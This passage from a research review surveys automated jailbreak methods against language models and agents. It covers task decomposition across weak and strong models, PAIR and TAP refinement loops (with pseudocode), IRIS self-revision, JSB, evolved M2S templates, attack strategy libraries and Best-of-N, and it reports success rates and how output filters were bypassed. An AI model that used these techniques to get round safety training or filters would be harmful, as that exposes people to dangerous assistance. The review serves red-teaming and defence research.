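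That pairing also gave the largest gain. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25.3% to 31.3%. Jones and colleagues used a different method for tasks that are harder to divide by hand. The weak model invented three related but harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weak model then received the solutions as worked examples. With Opus as the capable model, this raised Mixtral's success rate on 130 hacking tasks from 10.8% to 21.5%.

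### When splitting beats other attacks

Jones and colleagues didn't seriously try to jailbreak the capable model directly, so we can't tell from their results whether splitting is better than an ordinary jailbreak. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates and kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and more compliant strong models agreed on. Every attack could make twelve calls to the target per question. For decomposition, a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the sub-questions and chose the final answer. In a second version, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B to split harmless questions well.

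| Target | Direct question | PAIR | Crescendo | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 46.0% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question but answered 48.3% of the sub-questions. PAIR and Crescendo did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which often answered directly. On harmless questions that the target was willing to answer, splitting reduced accuracy because a weak model had to combine the answers. The method therefore helps mainly when the target would otherwise refuse.

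The figures for GPT-5 exaggerate the gain a little, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while the weak model at the end of a decomposition attack can always pick an option and will sometimes guess correctly. The weak model's own score, which was near chance, is therefore a fairer baseline than 1.3%. PAIR was also limited to twelve queries, compared with up to 90 in its original tests. No expert marked the answers, so "correct" means that several strong models agreed.

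### Agents that carry out the parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) comes closer to testing completed harmful tasks than multiple-choice questions do. It uses DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated workplace with databases, shared files and a messaging system. GPT-4o split each task into about six subtasks on average. The agent received the subtasks one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each, as if each had come from a different user. Only changes to the files and databases carried over.

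They tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Six refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts, even though refusing any part counted as refusing the task. These six agents' rate of full success, which meant passing every check on the final state of the workplace, rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and its full success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

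Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed this to overthinking. The frontier models had only one run each, so small differences between them mean little.

The result is harder to interpret for two reasons. The splitter also moved some harmful details out of the instructions and into files, so part of the effect comes from concealment rather than splitting. The experiment also didn't include a run of the same subtasks in a single conversation, which would have shown how much clearing the history contributed.

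The subtasks looked harmless to separate filters as well. Three safety classifiers each passed about 97% of them. That leaves more for a filter to catch than it might seem, because the attacker needs all the parts to get through. If a filter flags 3% of subtasks independently, the chance that it flags at least one of six is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

so it would interrupt about one task in six. The true figure would be lower if the flagged subtasks cluster in the same tasks. An attacker could also reword the blocked part and try again.

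### Partial refusals and stronger models

Liao and colleagues tested how eight target models respond to the separate questions. They used one model, with its refusals removed, to split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and later combine the answers. Only the model answering the questions changed. Overall, 89.7% of the answers contained no refusal, 7.2% were partial refusals and 3.2% were outright refusals.

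GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of the questions outright but partially refused 19.2%, the highest partial-refusal rate of any model. Its combined answers were still competitive with those from other models. DeepSeek refused 11.1% outright, and its combined answers were less useful to an attacker. A partial refusal may suggest that the model has detected a risk, but it can still give the composer usable material.

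Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to give answers that combined into something more useful. Four model judges compared the outputs in pairs, and some of the judges agreed poorly with each other. Their comparisons rank the outputs but don't show that any of them would have helped a real attacker.

Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Let R be the probability that the combined answers amount to something forbidden, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the distribution of its training data perfectly. Let Δ be the real model's average excess loss per answer, which measures how far it falls short of the ideal. For k questions of the same kind,

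|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

As a model improves, Δ shrinks and R can differ less from R*. If the training data already contain the scattered pieces of a harmful answer, so that R* is high, a good enough model must carry a similar risk. The theorem doesn't imply that risk always rises with size, and its bound is so loose that the experiment is better evidence. With five questions, the bound rules nothing out once Δ reaches 0.4. Δ adds up over a whole answer, so an excess loss of 0.001 per token reaches 0.4 in 400 tokens.

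### Finding an attack and running it

A decomposition attack needs all its parts each time someone runs it, but some turns in a conversation may have served only to find the prompts that worked. Wei and colleagues measured how many turns an attacker would have to repeat. They removed prompts from the beginning of an existing attack and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation where the target wrote new answers. Unlike M2S, this procedure drops some turns and leaves the others unchanged.

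Let vⱼ be the judge's score at turn j of the original conversation, and ṽⱼ,ₖ the score after replaying only the last k prompts up to that turn. The effective horizon is the smallest number of prompts that recovers the original score, within a tolerance ε:

H = min{k : ṽⱼ,ₖ ≥ vⱼ − ε}

Dividing H by j gives the effective-horizon ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the attacker needs every prompt. In one five-turn attack, the score climbed from 1 to the maximum of 5. In a new conversation, the last prompt alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5, so the effective horizon was 2 and the ratio was 0.4.

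Wei and colleagues applied this to two automated attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, on 200 harmful requests with up to five turns each. X-Teaming targeted Llama-3.3-70B, and TROJail targeted Llama-3.1-8B. Successful attacks of three or more turns had average ratios of about 0.5 to 0.6. Few of the X-Teaming successes took five turns, so the researchers repeated that test with 1,500 requests. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, or about 2.6 prompts out of five.

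For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. Each attack's ratio is 0.5 if it needed only the final prompt and 1 if it needed both. If s is the share that needed only the final prompt, the average is 1 − s/2, so s is 54% for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. In more than half of these successful two-turn attacks, the final prompt therefore worked as a single-turn attack, but a benchmark would record them all as multi-turn.

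Some of the short horizons may be due to luck, because each replay is also a new attempt at the request and the method keeps the shortest replay that works. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get firmer estimates, and note that the result depends on the judge. Longer attacks also needed more prompts of context, about 1.4 for two-turn attacks and 2.6 for five-turn ones, which the ratios can obscure.

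The main caveat is that an attacker may need a turn to find an attack but not to run it. An early prompt may show the attacker how the target responds, or lead to the wording that eventually works. A training experiment in the same paper supports this. TROJail normally gives every prompt in a successful conversation the same credit for the outcome. When Wei and colleagues removed this credit from the prompts before the effective horizon, the trained attacker improved in five of nine tests and got worse in the other four. When they kept 10% to 30% of it, the attacker improved in all nine, by 6.9 percentage points on average. Early prompts seem to deserve some credit, but less than later ones.

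Earlier turns can also make an attack less likely to succeed. In another experiment, the researchers took failed five-turn attacks, went back to the highest-scoring turn and kept only the prompts needed to recover that score. They then allowed up to five more turns. Across six targets, this raised X-Teaming's success rate by an average of 17.4 points, against 8.8 points when the attack continued from the whole failed conversation. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate rose from 13.8% to 33.9% with the shortened history and to 22.0% with the full one. Shortening the history takes extra queries. X-Teaming made up for them by finishing sooner, but another attack, ActorBreaker, needed 8.6 queries per request instead of 6.1.

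Finding an attack can take far more or far fewer queries to the target than running it. MAJIC needed about a dozen queries to find a working prompt for GPT-4o, which anyone could then try with a single query. The splitter in DecompBench wrote its subtasks without querying the target, but carrying them out takes about six prompts every time. Suspending users after several refusals would hinder MAJIC's search but do little against the split tasks, most of which the target never refused.

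## Refinement loops driven by feedback

MAJIC uses the target's response to choose among rewrites it already has. In a full refinement loop such as PAIR, the attacker model writes each new prompt itself. Many later loops copy PAIR's structure or use it as a baseline. Chao and colleagues set it up like this:

```
for each of N streams:
    history = empty
    repeat up to K times:
        prompt   = attacker_model(goal, history)
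        response = target(prompt)
        score    = judge(prompt, response)
        if score = 1, return prompt
        add prompt, response and score to history
return "no jailbreak found"
```

Suppose the theatre's visitor runs this against the chatbot. The attacker model's first prompt is a quiz question whose answer is the culprit. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss how the play ends, and the judge returns 0. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, then writes a prompt about the butler's motives that doesn't mention the ending.

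N is the number of parallel streams, each with its own history, and K is the number of rounds per stream, or depth. The first prompt in each stream has no feedback to use. The main experiments ran 30 streams of three rounds, so up to 30 of the 90 queries are first attempts and at most 60 respond to a failure. Chao and colleagues tried greater depths and found that a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second query. Beyond 50 rounds, the success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. They therefore chose many short streams, so it is unclear how much of PAIR's success comes from feedback rather than from 30 fresh starts.

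They tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

A successful attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents. The wording of the attacker model's instructions mattered a good deal. Of the three versions, the one based on role-play found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. In another test, removing the worked examples from the instructions reduced the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the self-assessment reduced it only to 87%. The smaller drop could be ordinary variation between runs, since the same attacker and target had scored 88% in the main experiment.

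### Branching and pruning

A PAIR stream that takes a wrong turn has only its remaining rounds to recover. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, replaced the streams with a tree. Each round of their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in the tree.
2. An evaluator model deletes variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
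3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If there is no 10, the software keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

The first deletion saves queries because the target never receives the deleted prompts. For example, if the visitor's attacker model drifted into asking who wrote the play, that prompt would be deleted. The second deletion focuses the next round on the failed prompts that came closest to working. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no deletions.

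Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, with the same attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. These are five of their nine targets:

| Target | TAP | TAP's average queries | PAIR | PAIR's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
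| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 and averaged exactly 60 queries, so 60 was presumably its limit. TAP could send up to 40 prompts in a single round, and on Claude 3 Opus it averaged nearly twice PAIR's limit. TAP's higher query limit may explain its better result there.

As with MAJIC, much of TAP's apparent advantage over PAIR in query count comes from failing less often. If each of PAIR's 28 failures on GPT-4 Turbo used 60 queries, its 22 successes took about 31 each, while TAP's successes took at most 27 each.

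Mehrotra and colleagues also removed one component of TAP at a time, again on GPT-4 Turbo. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell from 84% to 72%, and TAP needed more queries, 55.4 on average. The drop in success is only six of 50 requests and could be chance, but the increase in queries is clear. Without branching, the success rate was only 48%, with an average of 33.1 queries.

That second comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. To make up for the missing branches, the researchers ran the single chain 40 times per request and counted any success. The overall average of 33.1 queries means that failed requests averaged at most about 63, or fewer than two per chain, although each chain could run for ten rounds. The chains probably ended early because each held only one prompt and stopped when the evaluator deleted it. The experiment therefore compared a tree with 40 very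 short chains. Branching does protect the search from a bad rewrite, but this experiment doesn't show how TAP would compare with a single chain that kept going.

### Rewriting the prompt, then revising the answer

PAIR and TAP change only the prompt. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) introduced IRIS (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak), which adds a step that changes the answer and uses one model as both attacker and target.

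The first stage rewrites the prompt. The software sends the request and treats any reply of fewer than 20 words as a refusal. If the model refuses, the software asks the same model to explain why and to modify the prompt, repeating this up to four times. One or two rounds were enough more than 80% of the time.

The second stage starts once the model has given a longer reply, which may still be harmless. The software passes that reply back to the model, asks it to rate how harmful the text is, and asks for a version that would get the highest rating. The attack takes at most 13 queries, including those in which the model acts as the attacker.

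IRIS succeeded on 98% of 50 requests with GPT-4 and 92% with GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a person, using an average of 6.7 and 5.3 queries. The IRIS paper lists success rates of 74% and 76% for TAP and 60% and 44% for PAIR, taken from Mehrotra and colleagues. They tested an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, so only the GPT-4 results compare the methods on the same model.

Much of the success came from the second stage. With two tries per request, the first stage alone reached 68% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4 Turbo, while both stages together reached 100% and 98%. Ramesh and colleagues also gave the second stage other texts to revise, in place of the reply that the first stage had obtained:

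| Target | Reply from the first stage | Harmless answer | Irrelevant text | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 92% | 80% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 86% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 84% | 82% | 60% |

On the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, starting from a harmless answer worked almost as well as the full method, so refining the prompt added little. On the January version and on Claude 3 Opus, the second stage was nearly useless without the right starting text. The Claude models also resisted the first stage, and their figures in the first column depend on prompts that GPT-4 Turbo refined.

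IRIS is the closest of these methods to the untested idea of asking for a draft and a revision in one prompt. In IRIS, however, the software checks the first answer before asking for the second and carries the text from one prompt to the next, so the second stage is a form of chaining. The irrelevant texts also show that the revision can work on a draft the target didn't write. Ramesh and colleagues applied the revision only once per attack, so they don't report whether repeating it would make an answer more harmful.

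### From a bare refusal to a diagnosis

The feedback in these loops varies widely in detail. In IRIS, the software can use the word count only to detect whether the model refused, although the model's explanation provides more information. PAIR's judge also gives a yes or a no, but the attacker model can read the whole reply. TAP's scale from 1 to 10 lets the software rank failures, which the second deletion requires.

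A guardrail can reduce the feedback an attacker gets by replacing the model's reply with a fixed sentence. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard as an output filter. On GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 22%, while TAP's fell only from 84% to 80%. On GPT-4o, TAP still succeeded 96% of the time, but the average number of queries it used rose from 16.2 to 50.0. Lost feedback may explain part of this, but the filter also blocks some answers that would otherwise have counted as successes.

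The most detailed feedback comes from a method published in October 2026. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, used Jev, an evaluation model that returns probabilities instead of written comments. For each reply, Jev answers four questions. It classifies the reply's stance (a refusal, an attempt to comply, a harmless reinterpretation and so on) and rates its relevance, specificity and completeness. The overall score multiplies the probability that the reply engages with the request by its specificity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

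m = P(engages) × S

Suppose the theatre's chatbot replies with general remarks about guilty butlers. Jev might give a 0.9 probability that the reply engages with the question and a specificity of one out of three, for a score of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. A yes-or-no judge would score the reply zero, the same as a flat refusal. With the diagnosis, the attacker model can keep its approach and ask for more detail instead of looking for a new disguise.

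Tan and colleagues' method, JSB (Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit), runs six threads that start from four general approaches. If a reply engages with the request and scores higher than before, the thread keeps its approach and asks for more detail or fuller coverage, whichever is weaker. Otherwise it switches approach. A thread that has tried every approach without progress restarts from the best point any thread has reached. The attacker model receives the reply, a score from 1 to 10, a one-sentence diagnosis and an instruction about what to try next, but never Jev's separate ratings.

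The attack reached an average ASR of 89.8% within ten queries across five open-source models, each tested on two sets of 100 requests. The models were old by the time of the study, and none had more than about nine billion parameters. The baselines used the same attacker model, Mixtral, and the same ten-query limit. One of them, AutoDAN-Turbo, draws on a library of strategies from earlier attacks.

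| Target | JSB | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, AdvBench | 84.4% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.6% |
| Five open models, MaliciousInstruct | 95.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 67% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66% | 62% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19% | 15% | 2% | 4% |

JSB came first in all 13 combinations of model and dataset, so its lead is probably real, though a gap of four requests in a hundred means little by itself. It is less clear that the diagnosis produced the lead, because ten queries leave little room for feedback. If the six threads take turns, six of the ten queries are opening prompts and only four respond to an earlier reply. No thread could have restarted from another's best point, since a thread must try every approach before restarting. The limit affects PAIR more, because with 30 parallel streams all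 of its first ten queries would be opening prompts and it would do no refinement.

A better judge could also raise the success rate without improving any prompt, because each method's own judge picks the one response to submit, and an independent classifier then decides whether it counts as a success. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) isolated the judge's effect by running PAIR with the same attacker models and different judges. Stronger judges picked better prompts, but the share of requests with at least one success among 25 attempts hardly changed. Some of JSB's advantage over PAIR and TAP, which used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, may therefore come from choosing the right attempt to submit.

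Tan and colleagues varied four parts of the set-up, including the query budget and the score at which the search stops. Raising the budget from ten queries to 40 increased JSB's average success rate on the open models only slightly, from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from five queries to 40 raised it from 14% to 31%, so extra attempts helped more on the harder target. Raising the stopping score from 0.5 to 0.8 increased success from 83.2% to 90.6% but nearly doubled the queries, from 6.7 to 13.0. A threshold of 0.9 used 22.3 queries without increasing success further.

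The third test replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B, an older and smaller attacker model. Against Qwen2.5-7B, JSB fell from 86% to 78%, PAIR from 57% to 37% and TAP from 76% to 32%. This is the paper's best evidence that JSB's guidance helps, since the guidance apparently matters more when the attacker model is weak. But the guidance includes ready-made instructions on which approach to try, and these could explain the result without any diagnosis.

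In the fourth test, the researchers applied filters to the final prompts and responses. Llama Guard reduced JSB's success on Qwen2.5-7B from 86% to 47% as an input filter and to 28% as an output filter. A filter based on Jev reduced it to 1%, which was almost inevitable because JSB tries to maximise the Jev score and the filter blocks responses where that score is high. The loop had also finished before the filters were applied, so it could not adapt to them.

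The simplest test is missing. It would keep JSB's threads, instructions, judge and budget the same and remove only the sentence of diagnosis from the attacker model's feedback. A second version could replace Jev's ratings with a single score when choosing the next approach. Without these tests, the 89.8% result shows that JSB as a whole works well on small open models, but gives little evidence of how much a diagnosis adds to a score.

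### Evolving the layout

All of these loops rewrite the wording of an attack. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) presents a self-refining version of M2S that keeps the wording and improves the layout that holds it. All four researchers were affiliated with AIM Intelligence, whose digest raised the question of self-refining single-turn attacks, and their experiment is the most direct test of it so far.

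The search starts with the three original M2S layouts. A language model proposes new templates based on how earlier ones performed. The software rejects any proposal that lacks slots for the user's turns, then fills the remaining templates with conversations from 12 sources. The target answers, the judge scores the answers from 0 to 1, and the best templates go into the next generation. The search stops when recent scores level off or it reaches the generation limit.

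PAIR keeps retrying the same request until something works. This method instead uses failures to improve a template, which is then applied to other conversations. The feedback is averaged over many requests, and each final prompt is single-turn.

GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge. In preliminary runs, a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success, as in the original M2S experiments, but the base layouts did so well by that standard that the search had little to improve. Kim and colleagues therefore raised the cut-off to 0.70. The search then ran for five generations and 230 trials, 103 of which (44.8%) succeeded.

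| Generation | Templates tested | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 base layouts | 50% |
| 2 | 3 templates | 45% |
| 3 | 3 templates | 43% |
| 4 | 2 evolved templates | 47% |
| 5 | 2 evolved templates | 38% |

The first generation did best and the last did worst. The bulleted list and the code layout each succeeded in 52.0% of trials, and the numbered list in 34.0%. The two evolved templates succeeded in 47.5% and 37.5%. Overall, the base layouts succeeded in 69 of 150 trials (46.0%) and the evolved ones in 34 of 80 (42.5%). That difference is well within chance, so neither group was clearly better.

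The counts also suggest that less evolution took place than "five generations" implies. The first three generations average 46%, exactly the combined rate of the base layouts, and the last two average 42.5%, exactly that of the evolved templates. This fits a search that tested only the three base layouts for three generations and introduced both evolved templates in the fourth. If so, the decline from 50% to 43% came from testing the same layouts on different conversations, and the evolved templates had two generations to improve.

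Kim and colleagues then ran a larger test, with 100 prompts for each combination of five templates and five models, or 2,500 trials. The averages by model were 64.8% for Qwen3-235B, 64.4% for GPT-4.1, 47.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, and zero for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages by template were much closer together:

| Template | Average over five models | Successes in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
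| First evolved template | 36.6% | 183 |
| Numbered list | 36.0% | 180 |
| Code | 35.8% | 179 |
| Bulleted list | 34.6% | 173 |
| Second evolved template | 33.2% | 166 |

One evolved template finished last, and the other finished first, beating the numbered list, which anyone can write by hand, by three successes in 500. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 20 points higher in this test than in the evolution run, with the same judge and cut-off. The paper attributes this to different sampling and warns against comparing the two results. The choice of conversations seems to have affected the success rate far more than the choice of template.

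The results don't support the paper's conclusion that "structure-level search reliably strengthens single-turn probes". They show no reliable improvement from one generation to the next, or from the base layouts to the evolved ones. They do show that software can invent new layouts that work about as well as the handmade ones, and a tester may want the new ones for variety.

The search may have had too little data to improve the templates. Each evolved template had 40 trials, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points. A tester would need nearly 400 trials of each template to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. With only 40, the software will often keep a template that scored well by chance. GPT-4.1's scores also tended to rise with the length of the answer, so the search may have rewarded long answers as well as harmful ones.

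GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored zero. Kim and colleagues call them "immune", but explain that they mean only that nothing succeeded under their prompts and cut-off. The templates had evolved against GPT-4.1, so this tested whether they would transfer. Nobody ran the loop against GPT-5 itself. Such a run would start at a disadvantage, because scores that are all close to zero give the software no basis for choosing between templates. GPT-5 was not immune to single-turn attacks in general, since most of the invented dialogues in *ContextualJailbreak* worked on it.

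### Lessons kept from one request to the next

PAIR starts each request with an empty history, so it may rediscover the same trick for many requests. An evolved template is one way to carry lessons from one request to the next. AutoDAN-Turbo instead stores its lessons as written strategies and looks up a suitable one for each new request. For the comparison with JSB, Tan and colleagues built AutoDAN-Turbo's library by attacking Llama-2-7B on 150 HarmBench requests, which produced 55 strategies, and then froze it. Its low scores therefore apply to a fixed library learned from one old model. They don't show how the method would perform if it kept learning from each new target.

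*SRTJ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps adding to its library. When an attack succeeds, the software summarises it as a general rule and tracks how often the rule is used and how often it works. Rules move between short-term, middle-term and long-term memory according to that record. For each new request, a logic solver selects compatible rules whose combination hasn't already failed, and a language model turns them into a prompt. The software also keeps a history of failed attempts, with a short analysis of what went wrong.

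SRTJ succeeded on 94.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-3.5, 90.5% against GPT-4o, 92.0% against Llama-3-70B and 75.0% against Llama-3-8B, averaging 87.9%. The paper lists 33.7% for PAIR and 81.9% for ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, but takes those figures from an earlier study. SRTJ used DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, as its attacker, which may explain some of its lead. The paper also describes the method as needing "only a single interaction", but this counts only the final prompt, not the attempts that produced it.

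The comparisons within SRTJ are more informative. On Llama-3-8B, success fell when a language model chose the rules without the solver. It fell further when a plain store of every successful prompt replaced the organised memory. The store held 171 prompts (about 278,000 tokens), and the organised memory held 56 rules (about 45,000 tokens). Keeping fewer, more general lessons therefore worked better than keeping everything. Most of the gain came within about four rounds of collecting and revising rules. The main experiments all used HarmBench, so it is unclear how well the rules would work on other kinds of request.

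An attack library can also be refined entirely in advance. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UNIATTACK, a system that condenses known attacks into reusable components and improves combinations of them in pilot runs. It then sends each finished prompt once, without further changes. Its attack success rate averaged 87.17% across its targets but was only 35.57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2.11% for PAIR on that model.

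Wang and colleagues report between 1.01 and 2.81 model calls per successful attack. These figures equal one call per request divided by the success rate (1/0.99 and 1/0.3557), so they leave out the pilot runs. Leaving them out is reasonable for an attacker who will use the same library thousands of times, but it makes the comparison with PAIR uneven, because PAIR repeats its search for every request.

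Training stores the lessons in the attacker model's weights instead of a written library. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for successful prompts, and after enough training the model may produce a good one on the first try. The single-turn attacker in *David vs. Goliath* is an example. A trained attacker may fail against a target that differs from the one it trained on. Panfilov and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers trained against one model often did poorly against newer ones. A written rule can have the same problem, but a person can read and replace it, whereas a trained attacker needs more training.

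### Stronger attacker models

A better attacker model can also improve a loop without any change to its procedure. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a human red teamer persuaded several leading models to act as attackers. Each one then planned an attack, conversed with the target, reviewed the result and tried again with its earlier failures still in context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best against GPT-4o. One had an attack success rate of 93% and the other 91%, though the paper's abstract and introduction differ on which was which. Human red teamers had reached 98%.

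Most first attempts failed, so the later cycles mattered, but the study doesn't show whether they helped because the attackers learned from feedback or because they had more tries. Nearly all the successful attacks were multi-turn, because the attacking models were much better at those. In early runs, the attackers judged their own success and often counted harmless answers as successes, so Kritz and colleagues added a separate judge.

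Panfilov and colleagues measured the effect of attacker strength on a much larger scale. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that none would refuse to take part, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They used PAIR, TAP, a persuasion method called PAP, and the multi-turn Crescendo. For each pair, they kept the best attack's result on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

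Average success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were generally harder to attack. What predicted success best for a given target was the gap between the two models. If a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

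and the median curve across most of the targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

For two equally capable models, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is about 31%. An attacker that scores 62% on the test, facing a target that scores 80%, should succeed about 9% of the time. If they swap roles, the predicted rate is about 68%. The release of a better open model can therefore make a deployed model easier to attack, even if the deployed model hasn't changed.

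The curve is a rough guide. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their test scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, but later Llama models returned to the general trend. MMLU-Pro also doesn't measure persuasion, although attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores on its social-science questions than on its scientific and technical ones.

IRIS's results also differ from what the curve predicts. Its attacker and target are the same model, so the gap is always zero and the success rate should be constant. Yet the rate rose from 18% on Llama-3-8B to 44% on Llama-3-70B, and from 62% on Llama-3.1-8B to 94% on Llama-3.1-70B. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater ability to follow the method's instructions. In IRIS, that ability helps the model both write the prompt and revise the answer, whereas the curve comes from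 attacks in which the target only responds.

Attacker strength also affects how to read a low score. In the October 2026 test, JSB succeeded on only 19% of requests against Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, but the attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, which dates from 2023. Given the pattern that Panfilov and colleagues found, one would expect a low success rate from such a mismatch, even against a target with ordinary safeguards. A developer can't infer from the 19% how the model would fare against the same loop with a 2026 attacker model.

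## Does refinement beat simply trying again?

To show that feedback helps a refinement loop, a researcher has to compare the loop with an attacker who sends the same number of prompts and ignores every reply.

Suppose the theatre's visitor has ten prompts to get the name of one culprit. She could send the same question in ten new chats and rely on the randomness in the chatbot's answers. She could have software write ten versions of the question without seeing any replies, which varies the prompts too. Or she could refine her question, reading each refusal before writing the next version. If refining works more often than the ten separate versions, she probably learned something from the refusals. She can't tell this by comparing refining only with asking once, because refining also gives her more attempts.

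### Success after several attempts

Let p be the probability that one fresh attempt succeeds on a particular request. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and T independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Some requests are much easier than others, so a tester has to work this out for each request and then average the results. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0.01:

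| | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 40% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Hard half | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| All requests, calculated separately | 20.5% | 54.5% | 81.7% |
| All requests, using the average p | 20.5% | 89.9% | 100% |

Ten attempts succeed on about 54% of requests. Putting the average p of 0.205 into the formula gives about 90%, because it treats every request as equally difficult. This overstates the success of repetition whenever p varies between requests. A refinement loop that succeeded on 70% of these requests would then seem worse than repetition, when it was about 16 points better. Differences in difficulty would also help explain why the three M2S layouts tended to fail on the same requests.

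They can also make an attack seem to get weaker with each attempt. In the example, the first attempt succeeds on 20.5% of requests, the second on 15.7% of those still unbroken, and the tenth on only 1.4%. The attack is the same each time, but by the tenth attempt almost all the easy requests have already been broken. Chao and colleagues found that a PAIR stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second query, but repeating an attack without learning from earlier attempts would produce the same pattern.

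### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeated attempts can succeed without refinement. The method makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, and sends new versions until one works or it reaches N attempts. It has no attacker model and doesn't use earlier failures.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested repeated variations of each prompt on 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 variations and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000. The researchers reviewed every flagged answer by hand, which is important because a faulty judge is more likely to count a false success when it checks up to 10,000 answers per request.

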